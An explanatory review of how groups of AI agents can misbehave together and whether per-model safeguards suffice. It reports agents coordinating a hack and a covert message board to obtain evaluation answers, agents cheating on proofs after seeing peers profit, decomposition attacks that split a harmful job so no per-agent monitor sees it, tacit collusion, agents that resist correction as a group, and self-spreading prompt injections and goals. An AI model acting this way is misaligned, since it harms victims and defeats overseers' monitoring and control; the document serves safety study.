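# Emergent misbehaviour and collusion among interacting AI agents, and whether single-model defences are enough

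## Agents, groups of agents, and defences that act on one model

An AI agent is a large language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a booking system, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. Companies now run agents in groups, where agents pass messages, edit the same files, trade in the same markets and give each other tasks. Most of the safeguards in use were developed for a single model. A developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, tests it, filters its inputs and outputs, monitors its actions and limits what it can access. Researchers began studying fairly recently whether these safeguards also make a group of agents safe. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident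 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### What counts as an agent, and as a group

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which a model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again until it finishes the task. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. An agent booking a conference trip can look up the dates, find that the conference has moved and change its flight search. A script that passes text through a model in a fixed order can't do that, so it isn't an agent in this sense. Reid and colleagues use "plans" for outputs that one would call planning if a person had produced them, without making any claim about an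 inner life, and they treat "negotiate" and "collude" the same way. An agent's trajectory is the record of its reasoning, messages and actions during a run.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose messages or actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Agents can interact without exchanging messages, for example when one reads a file that another wrote. Each running copy of a model works from its own context (the text available to it at that moment), so a thousand copies of one model are a thousand agents, but they all share any flaw in the model. A correlated failure occurs when many agents fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model or an environment. Reid and colleagues see no analogue to this in a workforce of independently minded employees.

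### Three ways agents meet

Some groups of agents are deliberately designed as teams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one that uses the company's Claude models to answer research questions. A lead agent reads the question, writes a plan and creates several helpers that search in parallel. It then collects their findings and decides whether to create more helpers. An agent that splits up a task and hands out the parts, as this lead does, is called an orchestrator, and the helpers are called sub-agents. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided the list and found them, while a single agent searching one company at a time failed. Such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as an ordinary chat.

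Teams have since grown much larger. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, also describe swarms, in which agents work on one problem without a lead, and looser arrangements in which, for example, a personnel agent and a finance agent have separate ongoing jobs and coordinate when their work overlaps. When the same group consulted companies for its 2026 report, it found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* cautions that developers often build a team where one agent would do better.

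Agents working for different owners also meet in markets and on the open web. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studies everyday cases in which different users' agents share a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. A company can end up in such a group without choosing to. If it builds a customer service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent, the company controls only one of the two agents in the conversation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents cooperate well when they can treat another agent as a tool, giving it a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have trouble when the other agent is a long-lived peer with its own goals and there is no hierarchy between them, which is roughly the situation of agents with different owners.

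In the remaining case, copies share an environment although their developer meant to isolate them. Developers routinely run the same test many times in parallel, each run in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and count the runs as independent. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, notes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. By the definition above, they became a multi-agent system once one could read what another had written.

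Who can install a defence depends largely on how the agents come to interact. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the rules that all the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as with a designed team or a developer's own test runs, and can change anything. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the rules of a shared platform, and each governs only its own agents. Open environments have no central authority, so it is sensible to distrust unknown agents by default.

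### Three failures and seven risk factors

The most widely used vocabulary for what can go wrong when AI agents interact comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, and sorts the rest by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

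Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but not if they mix the two. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. Each had learned its own rule adequately, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without the extra training.

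Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents that have different goals but could all gain by cooperating. This broad definition covers any outcome that could have been improved for one agent without making the others worse off. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if everyone's assistant did it, nobody could book a table.

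Collusion is cooperation that the agents' operators or the public did not want. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The algorithms were much simpler than language-model agents, and it is hard to ascribe any intent to them, but Hammond and colleagues think the figures strongly suggest that they adapted their pricing to collude. Collusion is explicit if the parties agree on it in messages and tacit if they reach it without messages, as sellers can by watching each other's prices. It can also occur between agents with the same goal. Several AI safety proposals have one model check or oppose another, and they depend on the two not cooperating.

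Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse. Any of the three can be emergent misbehaviour, meaning harmful group behaviour that does not appear when the same agents are tested alone.

The report also names seven conditions that make such failures more likely, whatever the agents' goals. In plain words, drawing partly on the summary in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, they are:

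- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, which leaves room for deception and for bargains that fall through.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, shifts the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: competition and repeated rounds of training favour agents with unwanted habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each reacting to the other, ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
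- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would help both sides, and agents that can bind themselves may use that power to threaten.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers use many agents at once, or use the links between agents to spread an attack.

### The defences that act on one model

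A single-model defence is a safeguard that trains, tests, filters, monitors or confines one model or agent at a time. The six main kinds differ in what they examine.

Safety training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries it. To stop the model from causing harm or helping with it, the developer rewards it in training for declining harmful requests and for behaving as its operators intend. The visible result is a refusal, which depends on what is in the individual agent's context, usually the request and the conversation around it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that refusals are the main safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

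Input and output classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that read what goes into it or what comes out of it to catch misuse the model might go along with. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, the classifiers on that model look for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one triggers, an older model handles the response and the user gets a notice. Who gets access to a model can depend on such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because of its safeguards against misuse, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Classifiers can inspect actions as well as text. In the Fermat run, one checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect.

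Prompt-injection filters address a weakness peculiar to language models, which receive instructions and data in the same form, as text. A prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that the agent then obeys as an instruction. An agent is compromised if it follows an attacker's instructions in this way or pursues a goal its operator did not give it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that attackers could use prompt injection to extract sensitive information, and could exploit the interactions between agents to spread computer viruses. A filter scans incoming material for text that looks like an instruction and removes or flags it before the agent acts on it. Operators can choose to have the filter scan messages from other agents too.

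A per-agent monitor, usually another language model, reads an agent's trajectory in real time or afterwards, and raises an alarm or halts the run. A classifier typically judges one request or command, but a monitor can follow a whole run and detect cheating or sabotage carried out through steps that look ordinary individually. It is a single-model defence because it judges each trajectory separately. Anderson knows of no current monitoring protocol that does otherwise.

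Sandboxes and permissions restrict what an agent can access, which limits the damage from a mistake or an attack, and they don't have to interpret anything correctly to work. Each of the thousand agents in the Fermat run had its own virtual machine with no internet access, and a single gateway passed its requests to the model, the code repository and the shared database. Permissions similarly limit access to accounts, files and payments. They get more complicated when agents can create other agents, and Reid and colleagues advise that a new agent should generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions.

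In pre-deployment evaluation, testers give the model prepared tasks and record what it can do and what it tends to do, so that the developer can hold back a dangerous model or add safeguards before release. Testers nearly always study one model in situations they thought of. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

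Developers combine these layers, and Martin says that no single one is enough to contain a team of agents. Unlike all six, a group-level defence watches several agents together or changes how they may interact. One simple way to change how they interact is to require agents to hand over work on a fixed form with named fields instead of in free text. A booking agent then sees that the departure airport is blank and asks for it, when it might otherwise have guessed.

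### The question, stated precisely

Suppose n agents interact and produce trajectories τ₁, …, τₙ. A single-model check is a function c that takes one trajectory and returns pass or fail. Harm is a function H of all the trajectories together, because it depends on the agents' combined effect on the outside world. The question of composition is whether a property that every agent has, such as safety, also holds for the group. Here, the question is whether H(τ₁, …, τₙ) can be harm when every c(τᵢ) is a pass, and if so, for which kinds of harm and in which kinds of group.

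Evaluations and per-agent monitors have different limitations. An evaluation produces its trajectories before the agents meet, so it leaves open, among other things, whether an agent will behave the same way once its inputs come from other agents. A per-agent monitor avoids that uncertainty because it works on trajectories from the actual encounter, but it still examines them one at a time. In the example of the two drivers, testing each on its home roads would reveal nothing. A monitor watching either driver during the encounter might well detect a blocked ambulance, but it would have trouble identifying which driver was at fault.

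Reid and colleagues doubted in 2025 that single-model defences are enough, writing that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Anderson makes the slightly weaker claim that safety properties often fail to compose. Single-model defences can still be useful if these claims are true. Many of the group failures in the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues begin as one agent's error, which the others accept and build on, so more reliable agents would mean fewer such failures. Groups can even be safer than their members, as when several agents vote and the majority overrules the one that is wrong. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the danger from groups comes from single-agent failures that spread, and how much would remain if every agent were sound on its own.

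The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments, incidents, tests of defences, and developer and government documents, which are best considered separately because they have different weaknesses. A proof establishes what can happen under its assumptions, but someone still has to show that real agents meet them. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and see what follows, but they also choose the agents and the task, and sometimes build in a temptation to misbehave. Incidents involve real systems and real victims. However, they have no comparison group, and outsiders depend on what the company lets them see; Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. Tests of a defence cover only the attacks that the testers tried, and a policy document records what an organisation says it does. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for convergence across several methods, largely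 because no current way of assessing groups of agents is reliable enough to support a conclusion alone.

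## Arguments that safe agents can form an unsafe group

### Harm split into harmless parts

Agents that each pass a check can cause harm together, most simply by each doing a harmless-looking part of a harmful job. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful aim into requests that together accomplish it, though no single request does. In this definition, one agent receives all the requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) examines a version in which the attacker gives them to separate agents in different user accounts, so no trajectory contains the whole job. One agent might list the software that a hospital runs, another write a test for a known flaw in that software, and a third draft a friendly email to the hospital's IT desk. System administrators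 have ordinary reasons to ask for any of these.

A better monitor does not solve this if it reads only one trajectory at a time. Suppose two pieces of work each have an ordinary use and do harm only in combination. An agent doing one piece can then produce the same trajectory, word for word, whether or not another agent is doing the other. A monitor that reads only that trajectory must either allow both the ordinary and the harmful use or block both.

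*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that safe agents can form an unsafe group, using a formal model of capabilities. The model consists of capabilities and rules of the form "whoever has all of these can also get that". A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never leads to anything forbidden. The proof needs only two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden one, f, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but two such agents can reach it by combining their capabilities. This could not happen if every rule required just one capability, because one of the agents could already have reached alone anything the pair could reach.

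Spera admits that the mathematics is old and the counterexample deliberately minimal; security engineers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones. Spera also examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found steps that need several capabilities at once in 42.6% of them. The records covered everyday tasks, so the figure shows that such steps are common, but not how often they lead to anything forbidden.

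Spera's conclusion that better components cannot repair the problem is too strong. The paper also proves that a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Developers can therefore restore safety with a rule on single agents, by choosing one capability from each such set and denying it to every agent. This also rules out every harmless use of the denied capabilities, a loss that developers already accept in a few fields. Anderson notes that the classifiers on Claude Fable are meant to block all queries in the highest-risk domains, and that other domains may remain open to splitting. Where the loss would be too great, someone has to check what the agents can do together. In Spera's model this check is quick to compute once someone has listed all the capabilities and rules, but making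 that list would be very hard for agents with a command line and a web browser.

The attacker is also vulnerable, because someone has to split up the task. According to Anderson, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to divide up an espionage campaign before other Claude agents carried out the parts, so at least one trajectory contained more than a fragment of the campaign. The developer has no such trajectory to read if the attacker plans by hand or uses an open-weight model on private hardware.

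### A cartel in which every seller follows instructions

Markets can produce harm that nobody planned. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the conditions under which competing sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

Suppose n sellers offer the same good at the same unit cost c. If they meet only once, each gains by slightly undercutting the others, until the price falls to c and nobody makes a profit. Now let them meet again and again, each following a simple rule: charge a high price as long as everyone has done so, and charge c for ever once anyone undercuts. At the high price the sellers together earn π per period, so each gets π/n. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on the next period, so that a euro then is worth δ euros now. A seller who sticks to the high price earns

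π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller who undercuts by a cent takes the whole market once, for a profit of almost π, and earns nothing afterwards. Sticking to the high price is therefore worthwhile if

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which is the same as δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for δ is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. If eight sellers together earn €100 a week at the high price and δ is 0.9, keeping that price is worth €125 to each seller and undercutting is worth €100, so the high price holds. If δ is 0.8, keeping the price is worth only €62.50, so each seller would rather undercut. When the condition holds, the high price is an equilibrium, meaning that no seller gains by departing from it alone. The threat to charge c is also credible, because a seller whose rivals charge c can do no better than charge c.

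Ivaldi and colleagues also express the threshold as an interest rate, which for n sellers must be no higher than 1/(n − 1) per period, or 100% for two sellers and about 14% for eight. Software can change its prices daily or faster, and an interest rate of 5% a year is about 0.014% a day, so impatience alone would not stop even thousands of sellers from colluding. The real obstacles are that new sellers can enter and undercut, costs differ, rivals' prices may be hard to see, and a large group will struggle to settle on one price without talking.

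This result fails if the sellers know which round is the last. In that round, T, they price at cost because no one can be punished later. They can foresee this in round T − 1, so nothing they do then affects round T, and they price at cost again. Machado's *Tacit Collusion* extends this argument back to round 1, so the only equilibrium for sellers who reason this way is to price at cost in every round. High prices can survive if another round is always likely enough, since uncertainty about the future only lowers δ. A test market with an announced last round could therefore make agents look more competitive than they would be in a real market.

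Collusion is only one possible outcome in this theory. Pricing at cost in every period is also an equilibrium, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economics offers little basis for predicting which equilibrium an industry will reach. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models reach the high price, and several have measured this.

Still, every seller in this derivation does what its owner asks, which is to make a profit. Telling the sellers to respect competition law might not help, because, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. A monitor that looks for messages between the sellers will find none. Testing a seller against simulated rivals that price at cost would not help either, since the rule then has it price at cost from the second round on. A per-agent monitor might notice a seller reasoning that a price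 cut would start a price war, but honest businesses think about price wars too, and telling the cases apart requires knowing costs and how the rivals behave.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, make a related argument about groups in which only some members are scrupulous. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and bring home a catch. If the ten suffer no penalty, the ninety have less reason to turn back next time. Bariach and Law agree that safer agents probably make for a safer group, but they want as much investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in training the agents. Their example fits any open market, where no developer can vouch for the other side's agents, but it does not show that a group made up only of safe agents can fail.

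### Ten checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose ten checkers examine a piece of code, and each misses a certain kind of fault with probability 0.1. If they err independently, all ten miss the fault with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model and always miss it together, the probability is 0.1, the same as with a single checker.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their contexts differ and their outputs are partly random. But even slight dependence can greatly raise the chance that every copy misses. Suppose the copies succeed or fail together in only 1% of cases and err independently in the rest. The probability that all ten miss is then 0.01 × 0.1 plus a negligible amount, or about one in a thousand, which is ten million times the probability for independent checkers.

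Testing one checker cannot show whether its misses are linked to those of other checkers, because it misses 10% of the faults either way. Testing one agent for misbehaviour has the same limit. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on a given day. On average one goes wrong per day, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, more than five agents fail on the same day less than once in a thousand days. If they are perfectly linked, all thousand agents fail together about once in a thousand days, and none fail on the other days. A company that can quickly shut down five agents may have no plan for shutting down a thousand at once.

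Anderson thinks that developers and outside evaluators underestimate this kind of risk. An agent can behave well nearly everywhere and badly in one particular setting, and if many copies share that setting, they may all misbehave at once. The trigger could be an idea that passes from agent to agent, or something in a place where they all work, such as a company's central code repository. Much of the worry about catastrophic AI concerns a different case, an agent that secretly pursues one bad goal wherever it is. Evidence that current models have no such goal is reassuring about that case, but a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe) that relies on the absence of a lasting hidden goal would not cover misbehaviour triggered by a shared setting. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family.

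Strictly speaking, correlated failure is not a case of safe agents forming an unsafe group, because every agent has the flaw. Work on single models therefore helps directly. If a developer cuts the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the shared failure also becomes ten times rarer. However, it would be wrong to assume that safety increases in proportion to the number of agents.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

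An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 for a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite having incentives to resist (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a longer list of conditions, which also requires that any sub-agents the system builds respect shutdown commands. This requirement does not cover agents that did not build one another. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) is an early attempt to study such agents, and covers two special cases in which they can always ask a human for supervision.

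*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from a one-agent model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The person knows the action's true value but sometimes makes mistakes. The agent is unsure of that value, so it can benefit from waiting because the person will usually stop a harmful action. In this model, an agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as acting or switching off. If its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, the agent waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). An agent that is very sure of the action's value, or that considers the person unreliable, does not wait.

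Agrawal and colleagues call an agent in a group individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. They call the group corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else.

An earlier version of the paper gives a simple example in which AI systems are corrigible individually but may not be as a group. Two nations each have an AI system that responds to cyber threats. With the other system off, each gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each is individually corrigible. With both on, each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because when one system acts, the other gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting.

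That example depends on rivalry between the agents, which the published version removes. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one marketing manager, and everyone gains or loses by the same amount. Each agent expects its own campaign to bring in 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. The manager's β is 1. The table of the agents' expectations lists agent 1's figure first.

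| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent narrowly prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48). When both are on, agent 1 does slightly better by acting if agent 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39), and if agent 1 acts, agent 2 prefers to act too (0.10 against 0.03). Both acting is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. An agent that waits lets the manager choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and acting prevents this.

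To sketch the proof, suppose agent 2 acts and agent 1 waits. The manager then chooses between campaign 2 alone, worth u₂, and both campaigns, worth f(u₁, u₂). Subtracting u₂ from both options doesn't change the manager's odds, because they depend only on the difference between the options. The result is the one-agent game for z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂, the amount that campaign 1 adds. Agent 1 therefore waits exactly when a lone agent with the same beliefs about z would wait.

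If the values add up, then z = u₁ and the other agent has no effect on z, so any number of individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group. Almost any other way of combining the values changes z, and beliefs that made an agent wait when alone may no longer do so. For example, with σ and β both equal to 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign is below the limit of 0.5, but a fixed bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns raises this to 0.55, above the limit.

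The advertising agents' value of 0.48 is close to the limit, but the result does not depend on this. If the same formula is applied to both agents and everything else stays the same, both agents acting is an equilibrium for any value above 0.3 in place of 0.48.

The manager's mistakes matter more, because if the manager never erred, it would pick the best of whatever options waiting left open, and the agents would never lose anything by waiting. The model also assumes that the agents move at the same time, without communicating, under a single overseer. Agrawal and colleagues say that communication could help agents settle on waiting or could make things worse. The biggest limitation is that the model covers agents that wait because they benefit from it. The result does not apply to a group of agents trained to wait no matter what the others do, but the theorem does not show whether training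 can produce such agents or keep them that way under pressure from other agents.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of agents that go rogue will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they started from, partly because agents with ambitious goals are more likely to recruit others. Such goals usually take more computing power and access than one agent has, so an agent pursuing one is more likely to get stuck and seek help. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of misbehaving agents have ambitious goals and half of these seek help, while only 1% of the rest do. Ambitious agents then make up about a third of the recruiters. If more capable models get stuck on modest goals only a tenth as often, the share rises above four fifths. Anderson therefore expects the effect to grow as models become more capable.

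Goals may also drift once a group exists. An agent that picks up a more ambitious goal has more use for influence, so it will try harder to spread the goal. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes one way goals could drift, in which updates to long-term memory turn an AI that was aligned at the start of a deployment into a consistent schemer. Anything that breaks up rogue groups, whether a monitor or an accident, also leaves the most persistent ones behind.

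Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face incident gives mixed evidence. The agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck, as one would expect from the argument. They also looked persistent, because they eventually set up their first message board again after OpenAI cleared it without detecting it. But according to Anderson, their goal did not grow beyond getting the answers to their own cybersecurity evaluations. Anderson also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones, after accounting for how hard agents try to spread them.

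The inference from persistence to ambition is weak, because a group can pursue a trivial goal stubbornly, as this one did. The argument about how groups form is better, but it assumes that some agents already have ambitious bad goals. It is therefore much more relevant to how serious a failure could become than to whether safe agents can fail together.

### The deflationary objection

People often sum up these results by saying that alignment does not compose, but they mean different things by alignment. For Spera, it means that an agent cannot reach a forbidden capability. For Agrawal and colleagues, it means that an agent prefers to wait when nobody else is active. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, defends the general claim and cites several experiments. In one, an agent is aligned if it follows its own default opinion, and conformity can push a population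 of such agents to the opposite opinion. In another, which measured a loss of ethical behaviour in teams, an agent is aligned if it follows a set of ethical principles. Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

A sceptic can build on that admission and argue that perhaps most group failures are just failures of individual agents within a group. Großmann recounts that in the Hugging Face attack, one agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Anderson thinks the agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar case at DeepMind, where some mathematical agents cheated by redefining notation and hesitant agents joined in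 after they saw cheats winning. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule because others do has a fault of its own, which better training might remove. Two of the DeepMind agents did resist. One filed bug reports and stopped proving theorems in protest, and the other complained on the public message board.

The sceptic is right about these cases. But a hesitant agent cheated only after watching others profit, so it might well have passed an honesty test taken alone. To find and train away that weakness, a developer has to put the agent among cheating peers, real or simulated.

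Another version of the objection treats the whole group as one large misaligned agent, which Anderson mentions as a possible way to describe the swarm. This description is reasonable, but it does not make the existing defences sufficient, because the group's trajectory would then be everything its members did, and a per-agent monitor covers only part of that.

In the most interesting version of this argument, agents that fully understood and shared the goal of the whole system would leave much less of a gap between individual and group safety. This is true of split tasks when the agents are honest and well informed. An agent that knew its software list was for an attack on a hospital could refuse to write it, but the attacker decides what each agent hears. In the pricing game, a shared goal could make things worse, since sellers that all cared about their joint profit would be a cartel from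 the start. Copies of a model may already share a goal completely and still have the same blind spot. The advertising agents share every gain and loss, and in the variant with a bonus, both acting is still an equilibrium even when they hold identical beliefs. The gap closes there only if each agent also puts the overseer's control ahead of its own estimate of what is best, whatever the other agents do.

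So the objection applies to much of the danger, mainly where a group spreads or amplifies faults that its members already had. It is much weaker for divided tasks and tacit collusion, where harm can occur even if every agent has a perfect record. A defence against these has to combine information from several agents, change the rules under which they interact, or forbid some actions that are harmless by themselves. Großmann objects that aligning groups only moves the problem up a level, because a well-behaved group still has to deal with people, institutions and other groups. This is a fair warning against treating any level as the last, but a company that runs a thousand agents can at least check the level it controls.

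## Experiments in which one compromised agent influences others

Single-agent defences are most likely to work against a fault that spreads, because every agent along the way can refuse to pass it on. To test how well they work, researchers compromise one agent and measure the effect on the others. The compromised agent may send instructions, make false reports, leave notes in shared memory or files, use its position in the group, or make a claim look like the consensus. In some experiments, it passes on a preference through text that seems unrelated to that preference.

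Most of these experiments strongly favour the attacker, because the researchers pick the agent, optimise its instructions and arrange for it to meet others. The results are good evidence that this kind of influence is possible, but they tell us little about how often it would occur in ordinary use.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A prompt injection can spread from one agent to others if it includes an instruction to repeat the injection in the agent's output. In 2024, researchers built a worm that spread between different users' email assistants. Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate a text injection copying itself from agent to agent inside one application.

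Lee and Tiwari's application was a pipeline in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the injection, and others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer, refined the answer. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most attacks, Lee and Tiwari counted a success only if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the injection. Data theft was harder because three agents had to cooperate: one to read the document, one to fetch confidential records and one to write code to send them out. For comparison, they also used an injection that told the first agent what to say to the second but did not copy itself.

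The results depended on how much of the conversation each agent could see. With a shared message history, an injection can still reach later agents after one agent ignores it, because they see the original text. With a local history, each agent sees only part of the earlier conversation, so a single refusal stops the injection from spreading. Self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often with local histories, while attacks that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. With shared histories and longer pipelines, however, data theft worked slightly better without self-copying, probably because agents could make mistakes when reproducing the text exactly.

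Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents who talked in random pairs, with one compromised agent at the start. Suppose I of the N agents carry the injection, and each meeting passes it on with probability p. The expected number of new carriers per turn is then about

p × I × (N − I) / (N − 1).

While I is small, this is roughly p × I, so growth is almost exponential. Later, carriers mostly meet other carriers, and growth levels off. Lee and Tiwari observed this S-shaped pattern, called logistic growth. The injection reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in just under 11. When agents meet in pairs, the number of carriers can at most double each turn, so even a perfectly contagious injection would have needed at least four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50.

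The spread in the town relied on a weakness in the agents' memory. The software retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. One sentence in the injection raised its score with GPT-4o from about 2 to 10 out of 10. Without that sentence, the injection died out after three turns.

Lee and Tiwari proposed tagging each message with the name of the agent that sent it, so that the recipient would not mistake it for a request from the user. Tagging alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, it reduced successful attacks to 3%, and combined with a special symbol marking text from other agents, it stopped all of them. That last result is probably too optimistic, because the symbol alone had also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the injection to it,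 after which 76% succeeded. They wrote their attacks by hand and concede that automatically generated ones might get past the tags.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead any agent adopting them to pass them on. Newer models are often harder to infect with them. The researchers had a language model rewrite the messages used to spread these ideas and goals over several generations, and kept the versions that spread best. In one setting, six agents worked on a coding project, and the compromised agent could only send direct messages. The others counted as infected only if their final memory files clearly advocated the idea.

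Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among nearly all the models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. If the compromised agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, few of the rest adopted any idea. Gemini agents that had adopted the idea often wrote scripts to preserve it, but they sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials.

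Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested longer chains, in which two agents talked, the software wiped their conversation, and the newly infected agent then talked to another agent. Ideas often changed as they spread. A message about American dominance eventually became one about the importance of the agents' own operating system, which still spread but no longer served the original purpose. Messages with instructions to take a specific action, including a harmful one such as deleting a user's files, stayed intact for longer because they also included instructions to copy the message exactly.

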